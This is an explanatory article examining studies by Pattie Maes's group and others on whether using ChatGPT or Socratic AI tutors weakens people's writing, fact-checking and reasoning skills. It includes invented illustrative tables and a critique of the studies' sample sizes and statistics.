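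In the poster, Hugenroth accepts that finding every flaw through a conversation feels slower than telling an ordinary chatbot to list or fix them. Hugenroth suggests questioning the writer only every other time, or combining the questions with direct feedback, and predicts that people will keep using the tool when they want to improve their critical thinking. That is plausible for a student on a writing course, but much less so for an employee with a report due that day.

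Microsoft presents AI-framed questioning as a way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and tells designers to test them with their actual users. Hugenroth proposes testing Critical Inker by having people write with it for several weeks and then without it, to see whether they have learned to find flaws themselves.

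## Do people reason better once the AI is gone?

Hugenroth wants to test Critical Inker's users again without the tool, because an AI can improve someone's work without improving their reasoning. A student might hand in an essay with fewer flaws, but a week later, without the tool, write one as flawed as those they wrote before using it.

An invented example shows how much performance and skill can differ. Ana, Ben and Carla each take a test with 20 flawed arguments and spot 10. Then, for a month, Ana practises with a chatbot that points out the flaws, Ben practises with one that asks questions, and Carla practises alone.

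| Flaws spotted, out of 20 (invented) | Before | During practice | Afterwards, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (AI gives answers) | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Ben (AI asks questions) | 10 | 15 | 14 |
| Carla (no AI) | 10 | 12 | 13 |

Ana does best while she has the chatbot, but she learns nothing. Ben gains four points, but Carla gains three without any AI, so the chatbot's questions may have added only one point. Without Carla for comparison, Ben's whole gain would seem to come from the chatbot. If Maes is right, people like Ben will outperform people like Ana once the AI is gone. For her tools to be worth using, people like Ben should also outperform people like Carla.

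### Writing essays with ChatGPT

Maes co-wrote her group's best-known study of this kind, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned 54 people, mostly students at five universities around Boston, to three groups of 18. One group could use only ChatGPT, another could use any website but no language model, and the third had no tools. In each of three sessions, participants had 20 minutes to write a short essay answering a question from the SAT, an American university admissions test, such as whether having too many choices is a problem.

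Everyone wore a headset with 32 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). The researchers used the recordings to estimate connectivity, meaning how closely the signal at one electrode follows the signal at another. They reported that connectivity was strongest in people who used no tools, weaker in people who used search engines, and weakest in people who used ChatGPT. They concluded that the more help people had, the less they engaged their own minds.

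After each session, an interviewer asked participants to quote a sentence from the essay they had just written. These are the numbers who quoted one correctly:

| Correct quotes, out of 18 | ChatGPT | Search engine | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session 1 | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Session 2 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| Session 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The gap in the first session is far too large to be chance. But the question surprised people that time, and once they expected it, most ChatGPT users could quote their essays too. They had probably given little attention to sentences they hadn't composed, and could give more when they had a reason to. People who used search engines did about as well as people without tools, so outside help doesn't by itself stop people from remembering what they wrote.

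Quoting a sentence is also a poor test of understanding. The interviewers also asked participants to summarise their arguments, which is a better test, but Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT* that the original paper gives no results for that question.

### Did ChatGPT leave a debt?

Kosmyna and colleagues called the downside of relying on AI "cognitive debt". The technology site The Decoder explains the term as meaning that relying on AI makes it harder for people to build and maintain their own thinking skills. According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992 to describe software teams that save time by releasing immature code and risk slower progress later.

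Evidence that using ChatGPT harms people's thinking later has to come from what they can do after they stop using it. The study had an optional fourth session to test this, and 18 people came back. Nine who had used ChatGPT wrote without tools, and nine who had written without tools used ChatGPT. Everyone chose a topic they had already written about.

The former ChatGPT users had weaker connectivity than the no-tools group had reached in its second and third sessions, which the researchers described as under-engagement. However, the no-tools group had by then practised writing unaided in the laboratory, while the former ChatGPT users were doing so for the first time. The no-tools group's first session is a fairer comparison, and the former ChatGPT users had stronger connectivity than that group had then. Their familiarity with the topic may also have affected the result. Stanković and colleagues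 suggest adding groups that keep the same tool and return to a familiar topic, which would help separate the effects of practice from those of ChatGPT.

Other results from the fourth session are mixed. Human teachers gave the former ChatGPT users' essays high marks, although the essays reused some vocabulary from the ChatGPT sessions. Only three of these nine users recognised all three topics they had written about, whereas all nine people from the no-tools group did.

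The quoting results would be more informative if the paper reported them consistently. In the interview results, seven of the nine former ChatGPT users quoted their new essay correctly, compared with one of the nine people who had just switched to ChatGPT. That would mean quoting depended on whether someone was using ChatGPT that day, not on whether they had used it before, which is evidence against a lasting debt. But Stanković and colleagues found that the paper's discussion reports the opposite result. In the abstract, Kosmyna and colleagues also report higher recall among the people who switched to ChatGPT.

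Stanković and colleagues also object to the statistics. They calculate that a study like this needs about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The shortfall matters little for the huge quoting gap in the first session, but it matters a great deal for the brain recordings and for the final session, which had nine people in each group. The researchers ran up to 1,000 tests on pairs of electrodes, and Stanković and colleagues could not tell how the researchers chose the tests or whether they corrected properly for running so many. Even if ChatGPT had no effect, 1,000 uncorrected tests would produce about 50 "significant" differences at the usual 5% threshold.

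Weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation rather than less thinking. When connectivity fell among ChatGPT users in the third session, Kosmyna and colleagues attributed the drop to familiarity with the setup and suggested that the brain was working more efficiently.

The researchers had acknowledged some of these limits before the critique appeared. On the *Your Brain on ChatGPT* website, they call the work preliminary and list its small sample, single AI product and single type of task as limitations. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) ask journalists not to write that AI makes people "dumber" or causes "brain rot". The paper's abstract refers to "a likely decrease in learning skills", which is stronger than the website's "potential changes", and the data support the website's wording.

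The study is evidence for Maes's warning that people who have ChatGPT write an essay often pay less attention to it. It provides little evidence about whether their ability declines, and none about Socratic tutoring, because everyone in the ChatGPT group used an ordinary chatbot.

### A month of AI fact-checking

Members of Maes's group tested lasting skill more directly in a study of fake news, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), which Maes co-authored. They recruited 105 people, of whom 67 completed the study and passed its attention checks. Hugenroth's team cites the study in the Critical Inker paper as a reason to build tools that make writers reason.

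Participants attended three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they first judged whether news items, which paired a headline with an image, were real or generated by AI. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that searched the web and tried to persuade them of the right answer. Finally, they judged new items alone. Before the study, the researchers removed the six items that the chatbot got wrong, so people could safely follow its advice.

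With the chatbot, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. People who started with the wrong answer changed it in 81% of conversations. The results without the chatbot were much worse:

| Unaided accuracy | Change from week 0 to week 4 |
|---|---|
| Before talking to the chatbot | 6.8 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| On new items afterwards | 15.3 points lower (statistically significant) |

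Rani and colleagues warn that AI may eventually weaken people's ability to detect misinformation. But the study had no group that judged the same news without AI, so participants' decline might have happened anyway. They may have been bored or tired by the end of the third session. They did much better at the start of each session than a lasting loss of skill would predict, and the researchers mention fatigue and short-term dependence as possible causes. Each session also used different items, and almost all of the decline came from fakes, so the later fakes may have been harder to spot.

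The firmer result is that people were no better at judging news themselves after a month of hearing correct explanations of why it was real or fake. Three sessions is not much practice, but 18 of the 67 participants went from being sceptical to being more confident that the AI was teaching them.

The chatbot was meant to persuade, but it also sometimes asked guiding questions. Rani's team used a language model to label the tactics in each conversation and compared them with people's accuracy on fakes. Guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy while the chatbot was present (a correlation of −0.18) and higher accuracy afterwards (0.29). Maes would expect this pattern if questions make a task harder at the time but build skill for later.

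The correlation with accuracy before the conversations was even stronger, at 0.46. Rani and colleagues take this as a sign that questioning helped people learn over the month. It could equally mean that the chatbot asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. The team also examined many tactics, so one or two might appear statistically significant by chance. Some questions were linked to worse results. For example, people tended to be less accurate on their own after the chatbot asked how confident they were (−0.42). Only an experiment that randomly assigns people to a questioning or a persuading chatbot can show whether the questions build skill.

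### A Socratic tutor against an ordinary chatbot

In 2026, Clin Deffarges, Kosmyna and Maes compared a Socratic chatbot with an ordinary one in *Comparing Interaction Strategies for AI systems in a Learning Context*. They taught 50 people about nuclear safety protocols, a subject they chose because participants would know nothing about it. Participants watched a video, took a test, practised with an AI and then immediately took another test.

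People practiced in one of three ways. Some used an unrestricted chatbot like ChatGPT. Others used a Socratic chatbot that gave hints but never the final answer. The rest used a tutor that didn't converse, but made its questions easier or harder depending on how engaged they seemed. It estimated engagement from brain signals, which everyone's headband recorded.

People with the unrestricted chatbot learned the most, as measured by the improvement in their test scores. They beat both the Socratic chatbot group and the adaptive tutor group by more than 0.8 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that puts the average user of the unrestricted chatbot ahead of about 79% of people in either of those groups. Engagement, as measured by EEG, was highest with the adaptive tutor.

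Most people with the unrestricted chatbot just asked it for the answers. People with the Socratic version tried to reason from its hints at first, then gradually gave up. The subject may partly explain this. A reader can work out why one stabbing doesn't prove that video games cause violence, but someone who has never learned a safety rule can't work it out from a hint. The tests mostly asked for facts, which the unrestricted chatbot had supplied shortly before the second test.

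Clin Deffarges and colleagues argue that the unrestricted chatbot did well because the test came straight after practice, and that its users had not learned more deeply. This is plausible, since people often forget what they have crammed, but it remains a guess without a later test. It also gives no reason to expect the Socratic group to catch up, because those participants had stopped engaging with the hints. If Maes's group counts a win for Socratic tutoring as support and explains a loss by the timing of the test, the claim that Socratic tutoring protects learning becomes very hard to refute. Testing the same people again a month later on new problems could show that the claim is false.

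The experiment also shows that people whose brains are more engaged don't always learn more. Baradari, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), including Maes, had found something similar with NeuroChat, a chatbot that adapts to its user's brain signals. In their study, 24 people used both NeuroChat and an ordinary chatbot. They were more engaged with NeuroChat, but their short-term learning did not differ significantly. These results are further reason for caution about the essay study, where the researchers inferred a threat to learning partly from brain activity.

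### Results from other groups

Socratic tutoring did better in a trial in schools. *Socratic AI in K–12 Science Classrooms* reports a study that randomly assigned 90 tenth-grade students to three groups. One was a control group. The second learned science by building and defending arguments from evidence, a method called argument-driven inquiry. The third used the same method with ChatGPT's Study Mode as a Socratic tutor. Students with the AI improved more in scientific argumentation and critical thinking than either of the other groups.

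This trial supports Maes because it measured reasoning and compared the AI with good teaching that didn't use it. Socratic questions may help more when students are learning to argue than when they are memorising facts, which could also help explain the nuclear safety result. But no group used an ordinary chatbot for the same lessons, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from Socratic questions rather than from having an AI at all. The AI also had no significant effect on metacognitive self-regulation, the planning and checking of one's own learning, which students need most when no tutor is there to prompt them.

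The outside studies by Degen and Chen were less favourable. The Socratic AI did not measurably improve students' research questions, and explaining steps to an AI did not raise calculus scores. Both findings count against the idea that such methods reliably produce better results.

The timing of AI help may matter as much as its style. In *Are We Losing Our Minds to AI?*, Pillay (2026) describes research from the University of Chicago and the University of Toronto in which people analysed documents and argued critically. Having AI from the start improved their work when they were short of time, but when they had enough time, it made their work worse. They remembered less, narrowed their thinking too soon and stuck to the AI's first framing of the problem. People who used AI only after thinking the problem through engaged more deeply with opposing views.

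This fits Maes's belief that people should form a view before they see an answer, but a teacher could get the same effect without a Socratic tutor by telling students to write a first draft before they open ChatGPT. The essay study offers weak evidence for the same idea. The nine people who turned to ChatGPT after writing unaided had stronger brain connectivity than the regular ChatGPT users, and they asked it for information more often. But both results concern how people work with an AI, so neither shows that using it later in a task leaves them more skilled.

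### Lost ability or less effort?

Sam Gilbert, a cognition researcher at University College London, doubts that AI will make people lose skills on a large scale. Gilbert told Pillay that technology can reduce people's incentive to use an ability without reducing the ability itself. Maps gave people less reason to memorise routes, but people can still memorise them if they need to.

Much of the evidence fits this view. ChatGPT users were far better at quoting their own essays once they knew they would be asked to, and the people in the fake news study may have put in less effort after an AI did the work for them. An experiment could test this by paying people for each correct answer after the AI is gone. If the payment restored their accuracy, they had lost motivation, not skill.

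Rani and colleagues cite a study of doctors who became worse at detecting cancer on their own after using an AI tool. That would be harder to explain by a lack of incentive, since doctors have strong reasons to find cancer. But the study was observational, so something else that changed over the same period could have caused the decline.

Zana Buçinca, the cognitive forcing researcher, told Pillay that the expertise needed to catch an AI's mistakes comes from effort that the AI now lets people skip. Gilbert's point about maps is less reassuring here, because a student who gets through school with a chatbot may keep the capacity to learn logic but still be unable to spot a bad argument.

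Maes's homework example therefore requires only that students practise less and that nothing replaces the practice, not that AI damages anyone's brain. An hour-long experiment can't test that, and a month-long study of adults who have mostly finished their education is not much better. Researchers would have to follow students for years, with some using ordinary chatbots, some using Socratic ones and some using neither. As Pillay notes, long-term data on AI's effects are still missing, and the systems change faster than researchers can study them.
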